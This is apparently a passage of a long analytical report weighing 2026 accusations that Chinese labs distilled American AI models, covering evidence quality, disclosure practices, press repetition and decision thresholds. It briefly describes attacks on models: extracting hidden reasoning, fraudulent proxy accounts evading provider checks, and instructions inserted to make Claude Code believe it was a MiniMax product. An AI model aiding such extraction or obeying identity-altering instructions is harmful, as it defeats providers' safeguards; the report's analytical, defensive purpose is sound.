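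Ten weeks later OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts in July to extract hidden reasoning. The company attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, but said it was unclear whether all the operators came from a single actor. It did not disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

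News reports went further than the phrase "associated with", which, like "affiliated" in the Alibaba case, could cover a contractor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, described the individuals as working on Moonshot's behalf, and Ruberry wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot itself of wide-scale distillation to improve its models. Johnson also noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

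The dates limit what OpenAI's finding can show about K3. The activity was light from 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot released the model. The 16,000 requests OpenAI counted on those two days came too late to help train K3 as released, though they might have helped train a later version. Some of the earlier, lighter activity may not have come from distillers, since Tom's Hardware reports that academic researchers were testing a closely related weakness in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's systems in early July.

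OpenAI's finding agrees with Anthropic's September report, which says Moonshot used the same general method to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. The method alone doesn't identify Moonshot, since academics had also worked it out. Support from people who don't compete with Moonshot is rarer. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, eight researchers from seven institutions published findings in the summer that implicated both Moonshot and Z.ai.

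### What the government added

Officials had publicly accused Chinese labs several times before the agencies' advisory. Kratsios's memo of 23 April referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" two months after Anthropic had counted about 24,000 fraudulent ones. The similar figures are consistent with the White House having relied on Anthropic, but do not prove it. Lawfare notes that the memo also promised to share information about distillation with American companies, and OpenAI has passed its July findings to the government. A company could therefore hear its own finding repeated by the government and mistake it for independent confirmation.

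Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox News on 22 July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Watermarks would be valuable corroboration, but Bessent names no model or test in the remarks that Herald Business quotes, and he may only have meant that some Chinese models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. He said the administration would look into the matter in the coming days or weeks, but no official appears to have published a result.

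The joint advisory of 8 September is the most detailed official accusation. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, might have evidence that no AI company could get, such as a message between a lab's managers. The FBI can question witnesses and obtain records from American payment firms. The three agencies can also combine logs from several providers. The table lists their main assertions about each company. The entry for Z.ai comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

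| Company | Period | What it allegedly improved | American models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1 and V3 | 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3 | 18 models from the same four companies |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Qwen models | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | M2 | Claude Code, two Claude models, three Gemini models |
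| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 | Nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Reasoning | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |

The agencies are specific about what the companies did but much less so about how they know. In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they cite only one document, DeepSeek's technical report, as the source of the $5.6 million training cost they dispute. They do not say there whether the lists of models came from providers' logs, an intercept, an informant or a customer of the same resellers.

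Some details suggest that the agencies had information beyond the companies' published accusations. The agencies accused StepFun, a Shanghai start-up that none of the companies had publicly accused by September. They named three Chinese labs as distillers of Gemini, though Google had named none. They also alleged that MiniMax had inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Their list differs from the one Anthropic published two days later, which included Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun.

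Providers could have passed all of this to the agencies in private. The agencies also described central systems that route a lab's requests among several American providers according to availability and quotas. Someone comparing several providers' logs might infer such a system, but it would be easier to describe from inside the lab. This description is the advisory's strongest sign that the agencies had intelligence separate from the providers', but it is weak evidence.

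For example, suppose a company's accusation has left a reader 80% sure that Lab X ran a campaign, and the agencies then name X too. If they worked from their own information, they would name X 80% of the time when it was responsible and 5% of the time when it was not. If they only passed on the company's finding, they would name X whether or not it was responsible.

| Chance that the agencies used their own information | Factor by which the odds rise | Reader's confidence afterwards |
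|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 87% |
| 90% | 5.7 | 96% |
| 100% | 16 | 98% |

Even a 10% chance that the agencies were only repeating the company's claims removes almost two-thirds of the advisory's weight as evidence. The agencies could raise that weight considerably, without exposing any source, by stating which findings rest on information that did not come from the accusing companies.

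### The advisory's dates

Outsiders can use release dates to check the advisory. Some of the 12 American models on DeepSeek's list came out after the period the agencies gave, which ended in mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, then published updated versions under both names. The table shows the first version released after each American model.

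| American model in the advisory | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | No such names; perhaps GPT-4.1 mini and nano, April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
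| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available when DeepSeek trained the version of R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025. "GPT-4 Mini" might mean GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024 and would also have been available. Three of the models came out after mid-2025 however the names are interpreted, and Grok 4 is a borderline case.

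If we read the agencies charitably, as also meaning the later versions, most of the conflict goes away. V3.2 came out two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so DeepSeek could have used Sonnet's answers in the last stages of V3.2's training. But the period the agencies describe would then have to run to late 2025. The simplest explanation is that somebody carelessly attached a list covering all of 2025 to a sentence about an earlier period.

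The dates in MiniMax's entry don't fit either. The agencies wrote that the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. A later version could again explain the mismatch, since M2.1 followed in December. StepFun's dates do fit, since the newest model on its list, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, within the period the agencies gave.

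Moonshot's list contains other oddities. "Nano Banana" is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the agencies listed one model twice. That model generates images, but the list supposedly concerns programming, mathematics and training methods. The agencies also included GPT-oss-20b, which anyone may download, among the targets of a "malicious" campaign.

These lists may have come from a menu of available models. Transfer stations and routing software show customers such menus, which often use informal names for the models and may include open models beside closed ones. If the agencies saw a menu from a lab's internal system, it would show which models the lab could reach, a weaker finding than which ones it trained on. This is conjecture, but it would explain the nickname and the presence of GPT-oss-20b.

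The errors are a reason to give less weight to the advisory's details, including the statement that Moonshot took data from Fable 5 for K3, than to its general finding. They do not show that the six companies are innocent, and nobody can check the general finding by comparing release dates.

### What Chinese researchers published themselves

Some of the most independent evidence comes from the accused side. Reuters based its November 2026 article, which The Straits Times ran, on more than 300 Chinese records. Most of the people who wrote them had no reason to help an American accuser, and anyone can read the papers.

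In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described having GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents that work together on programming problems. The team used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. An earlier project at the university, in 2024, used OpenAI's o1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

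The papers are strong evidence for claim 5, that a lab trained a model on an American model's answers, because the people who did the training wrote it down. But they prove this only for particular smaller models, and the American models involved were mostly older ones from OpenAI. The 2024 project used 10,750 examples, while Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, about 14,000 times as many. The papers are also not evidence of hidden campaigns (claim 2), because a researcher who publishes the name of the teacher model is not hiding the distillation, although the same company could also have a secret project.

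These researchers may not have broken the provider's rules (claim 1). OpenAI stopped serving China directly in 2024, but Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud, so some of the teams may have had authorised access. OpenAI's rule against training competing models also has exceptions, and a university experiment is easier to excuse than a commercial Qwen model.

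Reuters also found that eight Chinese government agencies issued a policy package in January 2026 that encourages distillation for manufacturing, and that Shanghai and Shenzhen encourage techniques that save computing power (claim 7). None of the government documents includes an instruction to distil American models, and a factory could follow the policy by distilling Qwen, a Chinese model.

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, so Beijing knew of the accusations by then. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. A company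 that was already collecting answers might ask this, but so might one that wanted to avoid the accusation.

Reuters' sources disagreed on claim 6, which concerns how much of the Chinese models' ability came from American ones. A US official said Washington believed distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

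### The accusers' interests

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that compete with those of the labs they accuse. Many Chinese models have no monthly subscription fee, and Bloomberg's article on OpenAI's memo pointed out that widespread distillation could threaten American companies that have spent billions of dollars on data centres. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* noted that both companies were also moving towards stock-market listings when OpenAI accused people at Moonshot. Investors want to know why a cheap rival has nearly caught up, and if it did so by copying, the company it copied can hope to cut off its access.

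But an accusation also has drawbacks for the accuser. Anthropic has had to tell customers and investors that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks, and that others can copy some of what it sells. American law penalises companies that mislead investors about matters important to the business.

Anthropic also has a policy interest. Opponents of American controls on chip exports cite good Chinese models as evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic used its February disclosures to answer them, arguing that Chinese progress depended in significant part on American models and that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, so limits on chips restrain both ordinary training and copying. But if copied answers let a lab manage with fewer chips, the controls achieve less than their supporters hope.

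Anthropic's policy argument depends on claim 6. If answers from American models contributed little, good Chinese models remain evidence against chip controls, even if every account was fraudulent. Anthropic's statements about the effect of distillation therefore deserve more skepticism than its statements about who sent the requests. It has much less to gain from naming the wrong lab, because its case for chip controls would be equally strong whichever Chinese lab was responsible, and a mistake could embarrass the company.

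The government had reasons both to avoid making the accusations and to support them. Axios observed that the April memo could complicate President Trump's planned visit to Beijing, and officials published the advisory ten weeks before he was due to meet Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. An administration that wanted a calm meeting had some reason to stay quiet, which makes the charges a little more credible. However, Kratsios had publicly accused Moonshot in July, so the three agencies could hardly contradict him in September without embarrassing the White House.

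Sceptics of the accusations also have interests. Chinese state newspapers defend Chinese companies, and developers who build products on free Chinese models would suffer if Washington restricted those models. The academics who studied reasoning extraction and the reporters who read the Chinese research papers have less at stake than either side.

### The replies

Most of the accused companies have said little in public. The table lists the replies that received wide coverage.

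| Company | Accused by | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | OpenAI, Anthropic, the three agencies | No immediate answer to Reuters or Bloomberg in February 2026. In 2025 its researchers had denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, the White House, the three agencies, OpenAI | In July 2026 its head of business denied that K3's gains came from distilling existing models |
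| Alibaba | Anthropic, the three agencies | No response to Reuters' questions about its researchers' work |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, the three agencies | None widely reported |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Anthropic, the three agencies | None widely reported |
| StepFun | The three agencies | None widely reported |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic | None widely reported |
| SenseTime | Anthropic | None widely reported from the company. A former dean of one of its institutes had defended Chinese labs in general in June |

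DeepSeek made its denial during the peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. The researchers also acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web pages, which contain text by other AI models. Their statement concerns R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't establish whether DeepSeek used Claude, or used American models for later versions.

A company's silence about an accusation is evidence of guilt only if guilty companies stay silent more often than innocent ones. Suppose 70% of guilty companies and 60% of innocent ones would not answer. A reader who was 50% sure of a company's guilt should then be about 54% sure if it doesn't answer.

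Innocent companies have several reasons to keep quiet. Reporters often give them only a few hours to respond, which is too little time for a large group to establish what each employee and contractor did. A denial that later proves wrong could do more damage than saying nothing. Bessent has said that sanctions are possible, and a company's lawyers may worry that American officials would use any statement against it. China's Ministry of Commerce has answered on behalf of all the companies, and a company that added its own details might contradict it.

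A denial is about as weak a piece of evidence as silence, because a guilty company can easily issue one. It is more useful when it is specific enough to test. If a lab published where its training data came from, or let an outside examiner see the data, critics would have something to check. None of the eight companies appears to have done either.

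## How the cases are reported to governments and the public

An accused lab can't answer charges it hasn't seen, and outsiders can test only what the accuser publishes. American accusers have used five main forms of disclosure in 2026.

| Form | Example | What the public received | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company blog post | Anthropic on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, February | Volumes, targets and the kinds of evidence | The accused labs, and partners that received technical indicators |
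| Letter to legislators | Anthropic on Alibaba, June | The passages that reporters chose to quote | The recipients, if they asked for more |
| Social media post | Michael Kratsios on Moonshot AI, July | A few sentences | Officials with access to the same information |
| Government advisory | NSA, CISA and FBI on six companies, September | Tactics, and the American models each company allegedly copied | Officials, and AI companies for their own traffic |
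| Threat report | Anthropic on seven labs, September | Volumes, methods and descriptions of relayed requests | The accused labs, and partners that received the findings |

In its February post, Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post described the kinds of evidence it had, such as request metadata, but included none of the records. The accused labs could do more than other readers to check the claims, since DeepSeek, for example, could ask its own researchers whether they had used Claude. Anthropic also sent technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities, which could search their own records for matches.

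Anthropic's letter about Alibaba reached the public through Bloomberg and Reuters, which saw copies and reported on them on 24 June, two weeks after the letter's date. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, addressed it to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. White House officials also received the accusation, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The Reuters report, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), gives the dates and volume of the campaign but no evidence of who ran the accounts. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to give details.

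The accusation against Alibaba may have lowered its share price before outsiders could check the claim. Its American shares closed about 2.7% lower on the day the letter became public, The Free Press Journal reported. Its Hong Kong shares fell 4.4% the next day, when an index of Chinese technology companies fell 1.6%. Alibaba's lawsuit, filed the day before over the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company, may also have contributed.

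Kratsios's post gave the least detail, with no dates, volumes or sources. It opens with "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", as quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. A pseudonymous commentator wrote on X that K3 was already in internal evaluation by April or May, before Moonshot could plausibly have had Fable 5 for long enough to distil it. The commentator planned to wait for any evidence the government published. NDTV quotes no evidence for the commentator's claim either.

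The three agencies were more specific in their advisory. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they described the companies' tactics using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, and added four tactics that the catalogue lacks. One is software that automatically strips identifying details from requests. But SecureWorld's long account mentions no network addresses, domains or accounts that a reader could look up.

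Hacking advisories usually include such details. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force published 13 days earlier, runs to 36 pages and describes the hackers' infrastructure. The difference in audience may explain some of this. Thousands of organisations might find QTFY in their networks, so the agencies have to warn them publicly, whereas only a few AI and cloud companies can see distillation traffic, and the agencies can brief them privately.

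### Reasons to withhold evidence

The best reason for secrecy is to protect detection methods, because a lab that knows which detail exposed it will remove that detail. Providers also have to protect customers, because logs contain the private text of people who share accounts or addresses with the suspects. A government that quotes an informant or an intercepted channel may lose that source.

These reasons justify withholding some details better than others. Anthropic gains little by hiding the name of a proxy service it has already blocked, or the date it first suspected a lab. In its September report, Anthropic set out a sensible rule for its case about deceptive dating apps. It published only infrastructure that it judged to be under the operators' control and useful to other defenders, and it sent the details that concerned app stores directly to Apple and Google. For the distillation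 cases, it wrote only that it had included a small sample of the labs' techniques.

When a company keeps its evidence secret, outsiders can't tell whether that evidence is strong or whether it exists at all. The company could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file. If Anthropic had written down its case against MiniMax before MiniMax released its model, and published the hash that day, it could later show the file to a court or a reviewer. They could confirm that the attribution came before the release, but the hash would not show that it was right.

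### Two counts of the Alibaba campaign

Anthropic has published two sets of figures for Alibaba. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days.

| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
| Exchanges | Over 28.8 million | Over 151 million |
| Average per day | 640,000 | 1.6 million |
| Peak per day | Not reported | Nearly 3 million |
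| Accounts | Almost 25,000 | More than 3,500 at the peak; nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |

The two totals add up to about 180 million exchanges, but both periods include 1 May to 5 June, so some exchanges are counted twice. If the traffic described in the letter was steady, the overlap is about 23 million exchanges, and the total from 22 April to the end of July is about 157 million.

If the letter's count was complete, the daily rate of exchanges would also have risen sharply. At most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges would have come before 6 June, leaving at least 122 million in the last 56 days. That is at least 2.2 million a day, over three times the average in the letter.

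Anthropic has not explained the rise. Alibaba may have expanded the campaign in June, although Anthropic was by then trying to stop it. Anthropic may also have found traffic it had missed when it wrote to the senators, in which case the June figure was too low. Or it may have changed its method, for example from counting requests with a known prompt to counting everything the accounts sent, which would make the September figure too high.

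The account numbers are easier to reconcile. The letter's figure of 25,000 seems to count every account used over 45 days, while the figure of 3,500 is the peak. If 3,500 accounts were active at any time and each lasted about six days before Anthropic closed it, the operators would have used about 25,000 in 45 days. The six-day figure is only a guess. A reader who compared the two totals directly would conclude that the campaign had shrunk, when its daily traffic had grown.

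Counts of accounts, exchanges and tokens measure different things. The number of accounts shows how many identities the operators got past the provider's checks. The number of exchanges shows how often they used the model, and may include failures. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting reasoning, most of which it rejected.

Token counts depend on how much text the software resends. Suppose an AI agent completes a programming task in 50 exchanges, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The software usually sends the whole conversation with each request, so the model processes 2,000 tokens in the first exchange, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the last. The total is 2.55 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. About 1,160 short questions and answers of 2,200 tokens each would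 use the same number. An accuser could truthfully describe the task as 50 exchanges or as 2.55 million tokens.

The agencies reported "billions of tokens" across "millions of exchanges" for six companies since late 2024. Two days later, Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges over a few months to four of those companies. "Millions" can include 190 million, but the agencies probably either wrote it before they had Anthropic's latest count or used the word loosely.

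### How the press repeats accusations

Reuters included the word "says" in its headline about Alibaba, so readers know they are getting one party's account. Other editors have been less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* uses "allegedly" in the article but not in the headline, and the author notes that Anthropic does not outright say that the Chinese military used Claude. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* calls the campaigns "alleged" in a second headline for sharing on X, but not in the headline on the page.

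Headline writers also name a country in place of companies. The agencies accused six companies and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware. Defense One's headline was *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and CyberScoop's headline said the US government had accused China of distillation.

Some reports add claims, such as Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, which said Anthropic had accused the Chinese government of complicity. Neither Reuters nor Music Business Worldwide found that accusation in the same letter. Kundu also described 28.8 million exchanges as 28.8 million "conversations". If each conversation was a 50-exchange programming task, there were only 576,000 conversations.

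Summaries written by language models can also present accusations as fact. A language model wrote the summary in the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026). It first describes what American agencies "have accused" the companies of doing, then begins the next sentence with "This industrial-scale theft violates intellectual property rights". The OECD warns that its incident database does not represent its official views, but a researcher who counts the database's entries will count this one as a theft.

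Official documents can also repeat a company's claims. According to SecureWorld, the agencies' advisory includes several details from Anthropic's February post, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. A journalist who cites the advisory as a second source for these details may be relying on Anthropic for both.

A reporter can avoid most of these problems by asking the accuser where each finding came from and by naming the accuser next to the claim. The name fits even in a headline, for example "Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used 25,000 accounts".

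### Publishing other people's requests

Anthropic's September report contains private information about people it does not accuse of distillation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek relayed their own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic's investigators read some of those requests.

One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Another Moonshot customer, an engineer at a state-owned company, sent requests that exposed live passwords or keys belonging to several Chinese firms. A DeepSeek customer who worked in IT exposed credentials for a Russian government database. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police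 also used DeepSeek.

The first reason to publish is that customers need to know if a lab secretly sends their documents to a foreign company, so that they can change their passwords and choose another service. Few would have learned this from Moonshot. The public also has an interest in how states use AI to track people, and the person on the Chengdu cameras had no other way to find out.

The camera footage in the requests is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim of relaying. Anthropic can argue that a military analyst would hardly send such footage knowingly to an American company, but Tom's Hardware summarises other cases from the same report in which Chinese researchers with military links used Claude directly for weapons software. The subject of a request therefore cannot show which model its author thought was answering. Anthropic would need other evidence, such as instructions in the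 request that told the model to call itself Kimi.

The case against publishing is that these customers never dealt with Anthropic, accepted its terms or knew that it could read their files. Anthropic left out their names, but the Chinese authorities could use the published details to search Moonshot's records. Few people can have had an archive from hundreds of cameras around military sites in one city, so the user might be identified and punished for a security breach that Moonshot caused. Customers of other AI companies may also worry that an investigator will describe their requests in a report.

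Reporting that the labs relayed requests is easier to justify than reporting what particular customers asked. Anthropic could have written that the relayed traffic included material from security agencies in two countries, and privately warned the firms whose credentials it had seen. Readers would still have learned nearly everything that matters about the labs' conduct. The story would have been less striking, and it would have left out the surveillance of one person in Chengdu, which some readers will think important enough to outweigh the risk to the user.

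Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers, but that a Chinese technology company using DeepSeek was "almost certainly" unaware of the relaying. It did not explain why it was more certain in the DeepSeek case.

### What cybersecurity companies publish

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published *APT1*, a report that attributed break-ins at 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army in Shanghai. Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical indicators, including domain names and the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other companies could search their own networks. The report also described several of the hackers' online identities, including "UglyGorilla".

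Mandiant also explained its reasoning. It counted 1,905 times the hackers logged in to their infrastructure, and in 97% of them the address was in Shanghai and the computer used simplified Chinese. It gave the alternative explanation that another well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was running the same campaign next door to Unit 61398. The analyst Jeffrey Carr objected that Mandiant had not properly tested whether another country could be responsible, and he could argue the point in detail because the reasoning was public. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the unit, including the man they said was UglyGorilla.

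Mandiant had two advantages over Anthropic. It was investigating on behalf of victims, not as a victim itself, and hackers' malicious files contain no private customer text. It accepted that the hackers would change their methods after reading its report. Such exposure now hinders hackers less. Lawfare describes an espionage group, SilkParasite, that appears to use AI to write new malware quickly, and argues that published indicators would once have set such a group back significantly. Publication is still useful as evidence, however quickly attackers recover.

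For distillation, equivalent indicators might include the domains and network addresses of proxy services and the dates the provider closed each pool of accounts. Other providers could then check whether they had seen the same traffic. These details would link accounts to a reseller more often than to a lab, so the provider would still have to explain how it identified the lab.

### Sharing between rival companies

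OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026, according to The Insider. By pooling records, they can detect a proxy network that spreads its requests thinly across all three companies.

The three companies are also competitors, and American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to clarify the antitrust rules so that labs could share more information, according to RANE (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. The legal risk depends on what the companies share and what they agree to do. If Anthropic tells Google that an address sent 40,000 copies of one prompt, Google can decide for itself how to respond. If the three companies agree to stop serving a particular reseller, and that reseller also sells cheap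 Chinese models, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott by dominant firms.

Congress addressed a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cybersecurity threats. The law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily the following month. It also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it probably covers a campaign that uses stolen cards but may not cover a paying customer who trains a rival model on the answers. The three agencies called for wider sharing in September but, as SecureWorld notes, did not specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

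Sharing information between companies improves detection but can spoil corroboration, because a company that receives a rival's suspect list may find what it expects to find. Each company could reduce the problem by recording and dating its own attribution before it sees anyone else's.

### Independent review

In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a study commissioned by Microsoft, a team led by John Davis at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a separate body for attribution called the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. It would include technical experts from companies and universities, and specialists in policy and law. It would investigate major incidents when victims asked, and publish its findings and methods for others to review. Governments would have no formal representation, so that no state could be accused of influencing the findings.

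A distillation case would be hard for such a body to handle. A victim of hacking can hand over an infected computer, but an AI company would have to hand over customers' private requests. The consortium would also depend on the accuser for nearly all its evidence and could not compel a Chinese lab to provide its records. If its members worked for cloud or AI companies, Beijing would have reason to doubt its independence.

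Reviewers could instead work inside the accusing company, much as outside evaluators already test some AI models before release. They would read the attribution file under a confidentiality agreement and publish a verdict without revealing the evidence. They could check the volume of a campaign with a small random sample. If they drew 300 of the 151 million exchanges and every one carried the campaign's prompt, they could be 95% confident that at least about 99% of the total belonged to the campaign. If only 240 carried it, the best estimate would fall to about 121 million, with a margin of roughly 7 million either way.

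A random sample could miss the evidence of who ran the campaign, which may lie in a handful of records. To find it, the reviewers would need the right to search all the records, not just a file the company had prepared for them. They would also need investigative skills, which people who test models for dangerous abilities may not have. Some records may not exist. Anthropic found that a platform giving life-science researchers covert access to Claude had used a service under which the provider keeps no copy of the text.

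Members of Congress have begun to make similar complaints in other cases. In a letter to Anthropic about three unrelated safety incidents, Representative Greg Casar called one of the company's assurances "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs" (Casar, 2026). Reviewers inside the company could evaluate such an assurance without the company releasing its logs, as long as it could not veto what they published.

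### A checklist for disclosures

The questions below are relevant to any public accusation of distillation. The table applies them to Anthropic's September account of Alibaba and Kratsios's July post about Moonshot AI.

| Question | Anthropic on Alibaba | Kratsios on Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who exactly is the accused? | "Operators affiliated with Alibaba", and elsewhere Alibaba itself | The company |
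| When did it happen? | May to July | Not stated |
| How large was it, and how did the accuser count? | 151 million exchanges; no counting method | "Large scale"; no figure |
| What links the accounts to the accused? | Not stated | "Information" |
| Does the accuser consider other explanations? | No | No |
| Can outsiders test any part? | Yes, the release dates of the Claude and Qwen models it names | Yes, the release dates of Fable 5 and K3 |
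| Does the accuser identify findings that came from others? | No | No |
| Does it explain what it withheld? | Only that it published a sample of techniques | No |
| Does it include a reply from the accused? | No | No |
| Does it reconcile earlier figures? | No | No earlier figures |

Kratsios answered fewer of the questions than Anthropic did, but outsiders have tested his accusation more thoroughly. He named one American model and one Chinese model, and within a day researchers were comparing the models' release dates. Anthropic gave far more detail about Alibaba, but most of it concerns events that only Anthropic and the operators could have seen.

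Anthropic could easily fill several gaps in its reporting without helping distillers avoid detection. It could explain how the 151 million exchanges relate to the 28.8 million in its letter, whether it counted by account or by prompt, and how many accounts it closed in total.

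## How much proof each response requires

A response needs more proof when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. If a provider closes an honest customer's account by mistake, the customer can complain and get it back, but if a government freezes the wrong company's assets, the company may go out of business before it can win an appeal.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose p is the probability that an accusation is true. Acting on a false accusation costs C1, and failing to act on a true one costs C2. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when

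p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, or p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful action does 1 unit of harm and wrongly doing nothing does 4, the threshold for acting is 1/5, or 20%. If the harms are 9 and 1 instead, it is 90%. Equal harms give 50%, roughly the standard in an American civil trial. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives 10/11, or about 91%.

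In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, and only 9% of the flagged accounts belonged to the campaign. A provider that requires at least a 20% probability before banning an account should not ban those accounts on the flag alone. It could ask their owners for identification, which requires less proof because it harms an honest customer less than a ban does.

The formula works only if C2 is the harm that the response would prevent. If a lab's campaign does 4 units of damage but an export ban would stop only a quarter of it, C2 is 1 rather than 4. If C1 is also 1, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. This matters for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Two of the labs that Anthropic accused in September were already on it. The department listed SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang,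 and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, as Just Security notes. If Anthropic's account is right, neither listing prevented distillation.

C2 also depends on claim 6, that the rival model owes much of its ability to the copied answers. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, thinks that America's adversaries can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the spending, because "they can just distill and steal". If he is right, doing nothing is very harmful, so C2 is large. If distillation adds little, C2 is small, and a response with serious downsides is hard to justify even if the lab certainly ran a campaign.

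Retaliation harms the accusing government whether or not the accusation is true. If that harm is R, the threshold for acting becomes (C1 + R) / (C1 + C2). With C1 at 1, C2 at 4 and R at 1, it is 40%. With R at 4 it is 100%, so acting would bring no net benefit even if the government were certain the accusation was true.

Several other things don't fit easily into the formula.

- Secrecy. Publishing the evidence may reveal how the accuser got it, so an accuser may have a high p that nobody else can share.
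- Deterrence. Punishing one lab may discourage others, which raises the value of acting. But a lab that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to behave well.
- Repeated cases. A government that acts against seven labs, each time with 80% confidence, has a 79% chance of punishing at least one wrongly, if its errors are independent.
- Waiting. A decision-maker can often gather more evidence first, which the choice between acting and doing nothing ignores.

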